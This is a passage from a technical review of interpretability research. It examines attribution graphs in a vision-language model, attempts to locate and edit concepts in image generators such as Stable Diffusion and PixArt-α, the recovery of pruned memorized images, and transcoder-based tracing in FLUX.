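The one intervention that Yang and colleagues describe in detail tests the Mars graph. They gave the model the same prompt with a picture of Earth, traced a second graph, and noted which visual features represented Earth. Then they ran the model on the Mars picture again, suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers, and activated the Earth features in their place. For each of these features, the program changes the residual stream by

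h′ = h + (v − z) d

where z is the feature's activation on the original picture, v is the value the researchers chose, and d is the feature's decoder vector. Lowering a Mars feature from 4 to 0 subtracts four times its decoder vector. Raising an inactive Earth feature to 3 adds three times its decoder vector.

After the swap, the later features and the model's answer both changed to Earth. The change in the later features is more informative because the graph predicts that the visual features act through them. A strong enough intervention favoring "Earth" could have changed the answer without acting through those later features.

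However, the experiment made two changes at once, so it does not show whether the Mars features are necessary for "Mars" or whether the Earth features are sufficient for "Earth". The published example also does not compare this result with the effect of changing random features by the same amount.

Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model and judged the results by reading the outputs. The swap therefore tests whether the graph describes the replacement model, but Gemma itself might respond differently. Lindsey and colleagues had intervened on the original language model for this reason.

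The abstract nevertheless describes the interventions as proof that the circuits are causal. The main text refers readers to an appendix for detailed experiments, but the supplement contains no interventions. The paper does not report a success rate across many pictures or how often a swap failed.

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures such effects with an SAE instead of a graph, and reports that setting less than 0.5 percent of the SAE's features to zero changed 57 percent of a model's predictions. This is stronger evidence that the chosen features matter, because it covers many inputs.

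### A sea otter in two steps

Yang and colleagues traced two graphs for their photograph of a sea otter because "sea otter" takes two tokens. The first explains why the model continues the prompt "This is the image of a" with "sea", which it gave a probability of over 90 percent. The second adds "sea" to the prompt and explains why the model continues with "otter".

Both graphs contained a feature for sea lions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between the two animals and suggest that the language model may have a purely visual space, in which animals that look alike activate the same features. They point out that the feature was active before "sea" appeared in the prompt, so the word cannot have activated it.

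But the first graph explains the output "sea", which is also the first word of "sea lion". A feature that makes "sea" more likely would belong in that graph whether or not the animals look alike. The second graph even contains a feature for animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look nothing like otters. The features described in the main text as active on sea otters, seals and beavers are better evidence for a visual space, because a beaver looks broadly like an otter but doesn't have "sea" in its name.

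Another feature corresponded to a stretch of the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where most sea otters live. The prompt doesn't mention a place. The feature could help the model identify the animal, or the model could be retrieving a fact about otters after identifying it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing the feature and checking whether "otter" becomes less likely.

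### Adding numbers in a picture

In the third case, the image shows an unfinished sum, such as 1 + 2, and the model has to give the result. The graph contains several kinds of number features. One, in the lower layers, represents a number between 0 and 5. Another is active mainly on charts, with attention roughly on the part of the axis near 3. Others are active on groups of three objects. A group of features in higher layers is active on mathematical operations.

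Yang and colleagues emphasize different explanations in the main text and the supplement. In the main text, they write that the model seems to do part of the calculation in visual form, because the middle layers contain visual features for the resulting numeral, "3". In the supplement, they suggest that the features for mathematical operations carry out the addition in "semantic space", using the numbers' meanings instead of their appearance. The model could do both, but the graph does not establish how much each group of features contributes.

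The researchers acknowledge that they found it hard to separate features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. A visual "3" feature in the middle layers might be a step in the addition, or it might become active because other features have already produced the answer. The sum is also so common that the model may have memorized it. Testing pictures with different numbers would help distinguish these possibilities. If visual features perform the addition, replacing the features for "2" with those for "4" should change the result from 3 to 5, and the features between the numerals and the result should also change.

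The number feature in the lower layers also complicates the claim that visual and verbal concepts merge only around layer 20. Yang and colleagues note in the supplement that simple concepts such as numerals may merge earlier.

### Why five fingers instead of six?

The fourth picture shows a hand with six fingers. Given the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered "5". The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as "7" or "1".

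Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image tokens through features for the number five to the output "5". The output seemed to come mainly from a feature that represents both the sight of a hand and the number five, so the model appears to associate hands with five instead of counting the fingers. Features for the number two were also active in the upper layers, perhaps because hands usually come in pairs.

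The paper gives two accounts of why the model misses the sixth finger. According to the main text, visual features for "6" are suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers while hand features activate "five". According to the supplement, the researchers could not find any feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph. These accounts appear to conflict, because a feature has to be present before it can be suppressed.

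The phrase about unrelated numbers closely matches the observation about the logit for "6", so the main text may be describing the output and not an internal feature. In that case, there is no direct evidence of suppression, because the logit would be just as low if no signal for six had ever formed.

The two accounts also differ on where the fault lies. The main text attributes the error to both the vision encoder, which emphasizes a generic hand, and the language model, which amplifies that signal. The supplement attributes it more to the encoder. The reason given is that the addition graph has features for groups of three, which proves that the encoder can pass on the number of objects, while the finger graph has no such features.

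This argument is weak because the image tokens can contain information that has no feature in the graph. The transcoders may never have learned a feature for six, because few training pictures require one. If they did learn one, it could have been too weak to be among the 48 features allowed at each position, or the researchers could have removed it when they pruned the graph. The information could also be part of an error node. A graph for a picture of six apples would be a useful comparison. If it contained a feature for six and the graph for the hand did not, the difference would at least be related to hands.

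The encoder could also pass on information about six separate fingers without passing on their number. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of gap in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards with up to 49 stones, and to count up to 99 characters in text. The model never gave the right number for boards with 50 or more stones.

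They then trained a linear probe to detect whether each position on the board had a black stone. The sum of its detections matched the correct count on boards with up to 120 stones, although the probe had also trained only on boards with up to 49. When the researchers masked one to five of the detected stones on boards within the training range, the model's answer fell by exactly that number. The model therefore used the information about individual stones. But the researchers' program added up the probe's detections, so the experiment does not prove that the encoder represents the total. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with some errors in perception, in a large pretrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones.

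*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied counting in seven models, using 10,800 artificial pictures with 1 to 100 objects. A linear probe could recover the number of objects from early layers of the vision encoder, and the differences in accuracy between models were linked mainly to their language models. For example, InternVL3-1B chose the right number from 12 options 16 percent of the time and InternVL3-8B did so 77 percent of the time, although both use the InternViT vision encoder.

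The probes could have succeeded by detecting the total area of the dots instead of their number. Fu and colleagues trained them on pictures of equal-sized dots, in which more dots cover a larger area.

Neither study tested Gemma-3-4B or used hands, which almost always have five fingers, whereas stones and dots have no usual number. They do not prove that Gemma's encoder detects the sixth finger, but they make it risky to infer that the encoder failed from a feature's absence in a graph of the language model.

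Patching could provide a more direct test. *Counting Circuits* (2026) used 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of black dots. Patching the image tokens had a strong and stable effect before layer 15, and information about the count moved into the text tokens between layers 15 and 22. Researchers could do the same with two pictures of a hand, one with five fingers and one with six, in a model that counts both correctly. In Gemma, which answers "5" for the six-fingered hand, they could instead turn down the features for five. If the logit for "6" then rose above those for "7" and "1", the image tokens would contain some evidence for six that the model's tendency to answer "5" had outweighed.

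If the encoder is at fault, tracing the error would require transcoders for the encoder itself. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tried them in the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced the MLPs of the last layers, but fell when they replaced the MLPs at every layer and position. The early layers, which process the individual patches, were the hardest to replace, and a small detail such as a sixth finger may get lost there.

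### Finding the patches behind a word

Damianos and colleagues used the same model as Yang and colleagues but trained their own transcoders, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. They trained them first on 200 million tokens of text and then on 300 million tokens of pictures with text. On average, the transcoders left 4.9 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. SAEs trained on the MLP outputs for comparison left 4.8 percent unexplained.

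They then asked which patches of a photograph were behind a noun or adjective in its caption. For each patch p, they computed the score

S(p) = Σ f(i) · (d(i)ᵀ ∇y), summed over all features i and layers at p

where f(i) is a feature's activation, d(i) is its decoder vector, and ∇y is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP output in that layer. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active and pushes the MLP output in a direction that raises the logit. The researchers removed the 1, 5 or 10 patches with the highest scores and measured the fall in the word's probability. They also measured the change in entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more words.

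In the paper's examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders had a larger effect than removing those chosen with SAEs, and the transcoder patches looked more relevant to the word. The abstract describes the effects as "stronger and more stable", but the paper gives only example pictures as evidence. It reports no average effect, number of captions tested or measure of variation, so readers cannot check the claim about stability. It also does not include a comparison with random patches.

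The formula gives another reason for doubt. Within one layer, the sum of f(i)d(i) over all features is the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant. The total score therefore doesn't depend on how that output is split among the features. If the output is (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the total score is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.7 for any set of features that reconstructs the output exactly.

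The transcoders and the SAEs reconstruct the same MLP outputs with almost equal accuracy. If the researchers added up the scores at each patch, as the formula suggests, the two methods should rank the patches almost identically. Any difference would come from the reconstruction errors and the constants. The examples are therefore poor evidence that transcoders capture the model's computation better than SAEs do. Comparing individual features, or the connections between them, could reveal a difference that does not appear in these totals.

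Damianos and colleagues also traced graphs for words in the captions. In their examples, the paths to nouns and adjectives start from a few areas of the photograph, usually where the object is. This is consistent with the model using information from the object, but a token's position doesn't reliably indicate what information it contains. A path that starts at a dog's head may carry information from elsewhere in the picture.

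### Questions that do not need the picture

Damianos and colleagues added a control to check whether their method finds important patches even when the image is irrelevant. They paired photographs with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?", then again computed the scores and removed the highest-ranked patches.

The chosen patches had no visible connection to the answer, and removing them left the probability and entropy almost unchanged. Damianos and colleagues take this as evidence that transcoders respond only to real links between picture and text. Here too, they report individual examples but no totals.

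Any method of choosing patches should produce this ablation result. If the model does not use the photograph to add 20 and 30, removing any ten patches should have no effect. The experiment confirms that the model ignores irrelevant pictures, but it does not test how well the patches were chosen. The researchers did not run the control with SAEs, so it cannot support the comparison between the two methods.

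The graphs for these questions are more informative because they could have turned out differently. Links from patches of a street scene to "50" would have been a clear warning that the method invents connections. In the published examples, the graphs contain very few connections between the image tokens and the answer, so the method passed this test. A question about one object in a photograph that contains several would be a subtler and harder test.

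### Do hallucinated answers have different graphs?

Damianos and colleagues also looked for signs of hallucination in the overall shape of a graph. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark of pictures and questions that tend to cause hallucinations. The language model GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each answer, the researchers computed five measures from the graph:

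| Measure | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Average number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Average distance between a path's ends, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of the feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The last three differences were statistically significant but small. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, a value of 3.75 corresponds to activity spread evenly over about 42 features, and 3.71 to about 41. Damianos and colleagues describe hallucinated answers as relying on nearer tokens and on fewer, more dominant features.

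They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the five measures and tested it on answers it had not been trained on. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, was 0.68. Guessing should give 0.5, though the random baseline in this experiment reached 0.55. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on hallucinated and correct answers, was 60 percent.

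The AUC is based on only 150 answers, so its 95 percent range is wide, roughly 0.59 to 0.77 by a standard approximation. The detector is probably better than chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to compare it with other detectors. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and do not claim that the detector is competitive with methods based on the model's output.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Its predictions depended most on the distance between the ends of a path, which is partly determined by the length of the question and by how far into the answer the traced word comes. If hallucinated answers tend to be shorter, or to follow shorter questions, the classifier could be detecting length. The researchers compared it only with random guessing and with always predicting "hallucinated". A classifier that used only the lengths of the question and answer, or one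 that used the model's confidence in its answer, would be a better comparison.

Even if the differences are real, they may be by-products of hallucination. Damianos and colleagues did not change any features to see whether the errors went away, and they list this as future work. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reduced hallucinations by weakening the components they had linked to hallucination.

### Evidence from other models

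As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either study on another vision-language model. Damianos and colleagues trained new transcoders for the same model but did not repeat the four cases from the earlier study. Both groups list using a single model as a limitation. Yang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's encoder and its two-way attention among image tokens may have complicated the tracing, in which case other models might be easier to trace.

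The closest related work is on MedGemma-4B, a medical model based on Gemma 3. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined why medical models sometimes change a yes-or-no answer when the user rephrases the question. It used SAEs to trace part of the problem to a feature in layer 17 that responds to how the question is framed. On average, removing this feature restored 44.8 percent of the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", and it fully reversed 15 percent of the changed answers. Holding the feature at a fixed value reduced the number of changed answers by 31 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

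The Mars swap lacks these kinds of measurements, but the feature concerns the wording of the question, not the content of the picture. *PSF-Med* also found that some models with consistent answers largely ignored the image.

The feature in layer 17 may act through another in layer 29 that helps determine whether the model answers "yes" or "no". SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* provides a transcoder for each layer to test this path. SAIL Lab trained both transcoders on radiology reports without images, and their accuracy at image tokens is untested. The transcoders may help explain why rephrasing a question changes the answer, but they cannot yet trace how the model uses information from an X-ray.

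## Does locating a concept in an image generator make it editable?

An artist may ask a developer to remove their style from an image generator, or a company may object to pictures of its trademarked character. Retraining the whole model would be expensive and could make unrelated images worse, so researchers have tried to find which part of the network stores a concept and edit only that part. If restoring a layer's activity brings Van Gogh's style back into a picture, they infer that the layer stores the style and that changing the layer's weights will remove it, but either inference can be wrong.

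### Tracing a style through Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted activation patching to Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators whose early versions are U-Nets. In the clean run, they gave the model a caption such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", which removed the style from the picture. In the restored run, they copied one layer's activation from the clean run at every denoising step.

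An image has no logit for "Van Gogh", so the researchers calculated each layer's indirect effect from the CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches a caption. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so the restored image's score is enough to rank the layers. The researchers set the threshold for a recovery by asking people whether restored images matched their captions, using 10 prompts for each attribute. They then tested objects, styles, colours and actions on a larger set of captions, including 168 for objects and 560 for styles. They left out viewpoints and the number of objects because the unedited model often got these wrong.

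Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers, which bring the caption into the U-Net, mostly had little effect, although one in the middle of the network restored actions. Basu and colleagues concluded that the U-Net's knowledge is spread over many components.

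Copying at every denoising step makes this conclusion doubtful. Partway through the clean run, the unfinished picture already looks like a Van Gogh, and a layer's activation reflects that picture whether or not the layer helped create the style. Copying the activation may therefore transfer the picture itself. In another experiment, copying some layers' activations restored the image even after the researchers had added noise to the whole caption, which fits this explanation. Copying only at the first step would be a cleaner test, because both runs start from the same noise and differ only in their captions.

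### An edit in under a second

The text encoder, a version of CLIP with 12 blocks, gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, the only state that restored the picture was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh".

Basu and colleagues used this state for an editing method called Diff-QuickFix. It changes the layer's output matrix W so that the vector k for the original caption produces the output v of a replacement caption. The new matrix minimizes

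Σ‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

where W′ is the original matrix, the sum runs over caption pairs, and λ limits how far the matrix can change. The solution needs no training:

W = (λW′ + Σvkᵀ)(λI + Σkkᵀ)⁻¹

With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose W′ = 1.5 and k = 2, so the layer originally outputs 3. If the desired output is 1 and λ = 1, the new W is (1.5 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.7, and the output falls to 1.4. A smaller λ would bring the output closer to 1, but it would also change the outputs for other words more.

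An edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods available then. The researchers used these edits to remove styles and objects and to update facts. For prompts about the president of the United States, the CLIP-Score for "Donald Trump" fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for "Joe Biden" rose from 0.22 to 0.29. They also removed 50 artistic styles at once.

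They then applied the same edit to the other 11 self-attention layers, and it failed in all of them. This is better evidence for a link between tracing and editing than a successful edit alone, because it compares the traced layer with alternatives. But the edit was less likely to work in later layers anyway, because earlier layers had already added information about Van Gogh to the residual stream, and changing what one later layer adds does not remove it. The comparison also covered only attention layers, so it does not show whether editing an MLP would have worked.

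### Newer models without a single location

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on other generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the same single state in its text encoder, but SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5, did not. The researchers suggest that the single state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. In the U-Nets, about 5 percent of SD-XL's layers could restore an attribute, while DeepFloyd had no layer with a strong effect.

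They therefore proposed a different test, LocoGen, which removes a concept instead of restoring it. Most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few neighbouring ones receive "a painting". If the style disappears, those layers control it. LocoGen tries every position for this window of layers and looks for the smallest window that works. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a window of five has 66 possible positions, whereas testing every set of five layers, adjacent or not, would take about 12 million trials.

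The windows it found contained between two and five layers. The table shows the layer at which each one starts.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt |

OpenJourney is a fine-tuned model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so fine-tuning apparently left the locations in place. In DeepFloyd, prompts about the US president depended on a window starting at layer 12, and prompts about the British monarch on one starting at layer 6. Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the swap, and judged that the attribute had changed 92.58 percent of the time.

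Cross-attention layers controlled style in this experiment but could rarely restore it in the earlier one. Both results can be true if a style needs several cross-attention layers together, which can also make noising and denoising give different results.

Basu and colleagues also edited the weights at the locations they had found, using a formula similar to Diff-QuickFix. The edits worked in the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SD-XL, although style removal was weaker in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. The edits failed in DeepFloyd, even though swapping the prompt at the same layers changed the image.

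The edit probably fails on DeepFloyd because the formula changes the response only to the last token of the subject. In CLIP, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the last token summarizes the whole name. In T5, which DeepFloyd uses, information moves in both directions, and other tokens also carry the concept. An edit that covered all the tokens might succeed at the same layers. A correct location can therefore be useless to a particular editing method, and the failure on DeepFloyd is not evidence that LocoGen found the wrong place. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use T5 alongside CLIP, so the same problem could arise there.

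### Rendered words in Stable Diffusion 3

LocoGen's prompt swap does not carry over directly to diffusion transformers with joint attention, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. In these models, a block in the middle of the network takes text vectors that earlier blocks have already processed, so it cannot simply take a freshly encoded prompt instead.

In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used patching to find the attention layers that control words inside a picture, such as those on a sign. They ran the model on a prompt with the desired word, saved the keys and values that one attention layer computed from that prompt, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. They then used a text-recognition program to read the word in the new picture.

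Only layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3's 24 attention layers responded strongly. DeepFloyd also had one such layer out of 22, and SD-XL had three out of 70. These layers contain less than 1 percent of each model's parameters.

To check what the layers control, the researchers inserted a prompt with a different word and scene. The scene stayed close to the original, while the word tended to change. In Stable Diffusion 3, the change was incomplete. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with the original word fell from 0.54 to 0.28, but the match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.30. Layer 10 seems to matter more for removing the old word than for writing the new one.

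Removing a word is also the more practical use. Staniszewski and colleagues took 400 prompts that asked for offensive words and replaced each word with a harmless one, either in the whole model or only in the localized layer. In Stable Diffusion 3, the average toxicity of the text in the pictures was 0.015 with the full replacement and 0.018 with the local one. Structural similarity to the original picture, where 1 means identical, was 0.51 with the full replacement and 0.70 with the local one. The local edit therefore preserved more of the picture while reducing toxicity to almost the same level. But this edit repeats the patch that located the layer, so its success is little evidence about whether changing the layer's weights would work too.

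The researchers tested that separately in SD-XL by fine-tuning the three localized layers on 74,285 images containing text. The model then wrote words more accurately than when they fine-tuned all the cross-attention layers. Fine-tuning all of those layers also made the pictures less varied after about 20 passes through the data.

### Styles and characters in FLUX and PixArt-α

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for a wider range of concepts in three diffusion transformers: FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA. Their dataset contains 1,108 artists and 171 other targets, including celebrities, landmarks, animals and copyrighted characters. For each block, they measured how much the words for a concept add to the image tokens. The contribution of text token j to image token i is

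c(i, j) = ‖Σ attn(i, j) v(j) W_O‖, summed over the attention heads

where attn is the attention weight, v(j) is the text token's value vector, and W_O is the matrix that each head applies to its output. They averaged this over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and picked the blocks with the highest scores.

A large contribution doesn't prove that a block matters, so the researchers also tested the blocks by intervening. They replaced the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert" in the chosen blocks only. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt in four was enough to remove the style of about 80 percent of the artists. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, landmarks, celebrities and copyrighted characters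 were easier to remove than animals.

For PixArt-α, the researchers compared selecting blocks by contribution score with an exhaustive search over every window of six neighbouring blocks. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, from 0.848 to 0.767, and the blocks with the highest scores lowered it by 0.070. Selecting by score is thus a good shortcut, and it is about 28 times faster than the search.

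The FLUX results need more caution. The researchers overwrote the text entering the chosen blocks with text from a run on the neutral prompt. Unless the program restores the original text, each of those blocks passes neutral text to the next one, so the change can spread to blocks that nobody selected. A concept may therefore depend on more blocks than the experiment suggests. Patching only the keys and values, as in Stable Diffusion 3, avoids most of this problem.

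Zarei and colleagues tested weight editing only in PixArt-α. They fine-tuned five of the model's 28 blocks to remove the styles of 30 artists. This erased the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, preserved other concepts better, ran 15 to 20 percent faster and used about 30 percent less memory.

After the change of architecture, researchers could still control some concepts through a small part of the network, and different kinds of concept still depended on different parts. The single state in the text encoder had already disappeared in SD-XL. Locations vary too much between models for researchers to reuse a layer number from one model in another, and neither study of transformers edited the weights of FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

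### Does tracing predict the best place to edit?

An edit that works at a traced layer might also work at other layers, so its success does not show that tracing was needed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and used causal tracing to measure the effect of restoring the MLP outputs around each layer. They then used ROME, an editing method, to replace the fact with a false one, trying one layer at a time.

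Edits were generally no more successful where the tracing effect was larger, although they should be if tracing finds the best place to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

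ROME is a hard test for tracing because it succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer tested except the last, leaving few failures to predict. The researchers therefore tried three more editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The tracing effect still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did. It helped most in an artificial task where the edited model also received a noisy subject, which suggests that tracing partly measures how the model handles noise.

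Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, tracing would correctly identify which layers carry a fact on a given run, but edits at many other layers could also change the answer. They still see some value in tracing because it had pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME's edits work better on average than at other tokens.

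More recent evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak tracing effects. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues also compared individual facts at the same layer. Tracing could identify a layer that works well on average but still fail to identify the best layer for a particular fact.

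No one appears to have published the full experiment for an image generator, which would edit each block in turn for each artist and check whether the style disappears most completely where the tracing effect is largest. The fine-tuning studies of SD-XL and PixArt-α compare a few localized layers mainly with the whole set. Training fewer weights usually does less damage wherever they are, so five other blocks of PixArt-α might have preserved unrelated images just as well. Developers can also choose where to intervene without tracing. *SHIFT*, for example, steers FLUX.1 mainly in its double-stream blocks, which keep text and image apart.

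### Images that return after pruning

Even when an edit works on the prompts researchers test, the model may still be able to produce what they tried to remove. The clearest evidence comes from training images that a generator memorized and can reproduce almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reported that pruning a small number of neurons could permanently stop the model from reproducing these images without harming others. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) made a similar claim for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, where different groups of memorized prompts led to largely the same neurons.

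Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), a team that includes the developers of NeMo, tested in *Finding DoRI* whether pruning really removes memorized images from a model. They pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with either NeMo or another method, Wanda. For each memorized image, they then adjusted the numbers in the encoded prompt over 50 steps to make the pruned model better at reconstructing that image, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The table shows how many memorized images the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

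| Model | Original prompt | Adjusted prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 98% | not applicable |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The researchers tested whether the adjusted vectors themselves contained the picture, since reproducing it would then not show that it was still in the weights. They applied the same 50 steps to training images that the model had not memorized. This reproduced at most 2 percent of them, and reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. Pruning had therefore broken the link between the prompt and the image but left the image in the weights.

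Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different vectors could produce the same memorized image through different internal activity, and that the two pruning methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for that image. So a method can find similar neurons across groups of prompts and still miss other weights that can reproduce the image.

These results may not apply to concepts such as a style, because removing Van Gogh's style means changing every picture that might show it, whereas a memorized photograph is one specific picture. The researchers could test only Stable Diffusion 1.4, because no other model has a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. Still, the CLIP-Scores for Diff-QuickFix and LocoGen's edits come from written prompts, so they don't show whether adjusted vectors could restore an erased style.

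The researchers removed memorized images more reliably by fine-tuning all the model's weights than by trying to find a location to prune. They repeatedly searched for vectors that made the model reproduce an image, then fine-tuned the model to stop it from doing so.

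## How can an image generator be traced across its denoising steps?

Swapping the prompt in selected blocks of FLUX can show that those blocks help draw Batman, but the swap changes all of the thousands of features in each block at once. Mazur and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace individual features in FLUX.1[schnell]. Their method has to handle the model running four times for each picture and having separate streams for text and image, two complications that Gemma's graphs did not have.

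### Training transcoders for four steps

The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each text MLP and each image MLP in the first 16 double-stream blocks (numbered 0 to 15). Each transcoder has 49,152 features, 16 times the length of its input vectors.

The same MLP runs at every denoising step, but its inputs change a great deal as the noise disappears. Each transcoder therefore receives the denoising time t as well as the MLP's input x. A small network converts t into two vectors, which adjust x before the transcoder computes its features:

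x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

z = ReLU(W_enc x′ + b_enc)

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors. Suppose one entry of x is 2. With a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −1, it becomes 2 × (1 + 0.5) − 1 = 2. At a later step, with a scale of −0.5 and no shift, it becomes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A feature that activates only when this entry is above 1.5 would be active only at the earlier step.

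The researchers tested this adjustment by retraining the transcoders of blocks 6 and 12 without it. The image transcoders performed about as well as before, but the text transcoder in block 6 had roughly twice the error, and the one in block 12 needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error. A possible drawback of the adjustment is that the MLP receives only x, so a transcoder that also receives the step may predict the right output through a different computation.

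The training data came from 65,536 prompts written by users of the image generator Midjourney. The image transcoders left 4 to 30 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and the text transcoders only 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The text figures are low partly because FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most text positions contain no words. Errors on the actual words may be larger than these averages.

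Mazur and colleagues have published these transcoders, along with six SAEs that they trained for comparison in blocks 6, 12 and 18. With a similar number of active features, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs as well as the SAEs or slightly better.

### From one feature to a graph

A picture has no single output comparable to the logit for "Mars", so the researchers choose an internal feature as the target of each graph, such as one in block 10 of the image stream that is active on red areas. They also fix the prompt, the random seed, the denoising step and the position, which for an image feature is one of 1,024 patches. The graph accounts for the target's preactivation at that position and step.

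The preactivation is still useful when the feature is off. For example, if the red feature has a preactivation of −2 on a white sign, the graph can still show which words lowered that value.

The researchers run the chosen step once and freeze the attention weights and the normalization, as in a language model. FLUX also multiplies each MLP's output by a list of numbers, called a gate, before adding it to the residual stream. The gate depends only on the step and on the CLIP vector for the whole prompt, so it is constant within one graph. The weight of an arrow becomes

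A(s→t) = a(s) · (gate ⊙ dec(s))ᵀ g(t)

where g(t) is the target's encoder vector after the backward pass has carried it to the source's location, and a(s) and dec(s) have the same meaning as in a language model's graph.

Joint attention lets this backward pass cross between the text and image streams. Suppose a text feature has activation 5 on the word "red", and an image patch attends to that word with weight 0.1. Suppose also that, before this weight is applied, each unit of the feature's activation would add 0.8 to the target through the attention matrices. The feature then contributes 5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the target by this route. The same formula gives edges from image features to text features, because text tokens also attend to image patches.

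Tracing every source would take far too long. Even at about 80 active features per patch and block, the low end for these transcoders, the 15 blocks before block 15 contain more than a million active image features. The researchers therefore expand each graph backwards from its target, 50 features at a time, and stop after 1,000 backward passes. Features found but never traced go into separate error nodes, so their contributions stay in the total.

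Tracing one graph this way, including ablations to check it, took 30 to 60 minutes on an H100. Raising the limit from 500 passes to 1,500 doubled the size of the pruned graphs but only slightly improved their agreement with ablations in FLUX.

The resulting graph has a separate node for every position, about 10,600 nodes on average for an image target. The researchers merge each feature's nodes by adding up their contributions, which leaves about 890 nodes. Opposite effects can cancel in this sum, so if a feature adds 3 to the target at the wheel patches and subtracts 3 from it at the sky patches, its arrow has a weight of zero. The graph keeps a map of each feature's activation at each patch, but the map doesn't record the feature's contribution there.

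Pruning then reduces the graph to about 340 nodes and 21,000 arrows. The researchers apply the thresholds to each stream separately, because a common ranking could remove a stream with little influence from whole layers. For image targets, the remaining features supply a little under half of the quantity to be explained, and error nodes supply much of the rest.

### Moving a house from left to right

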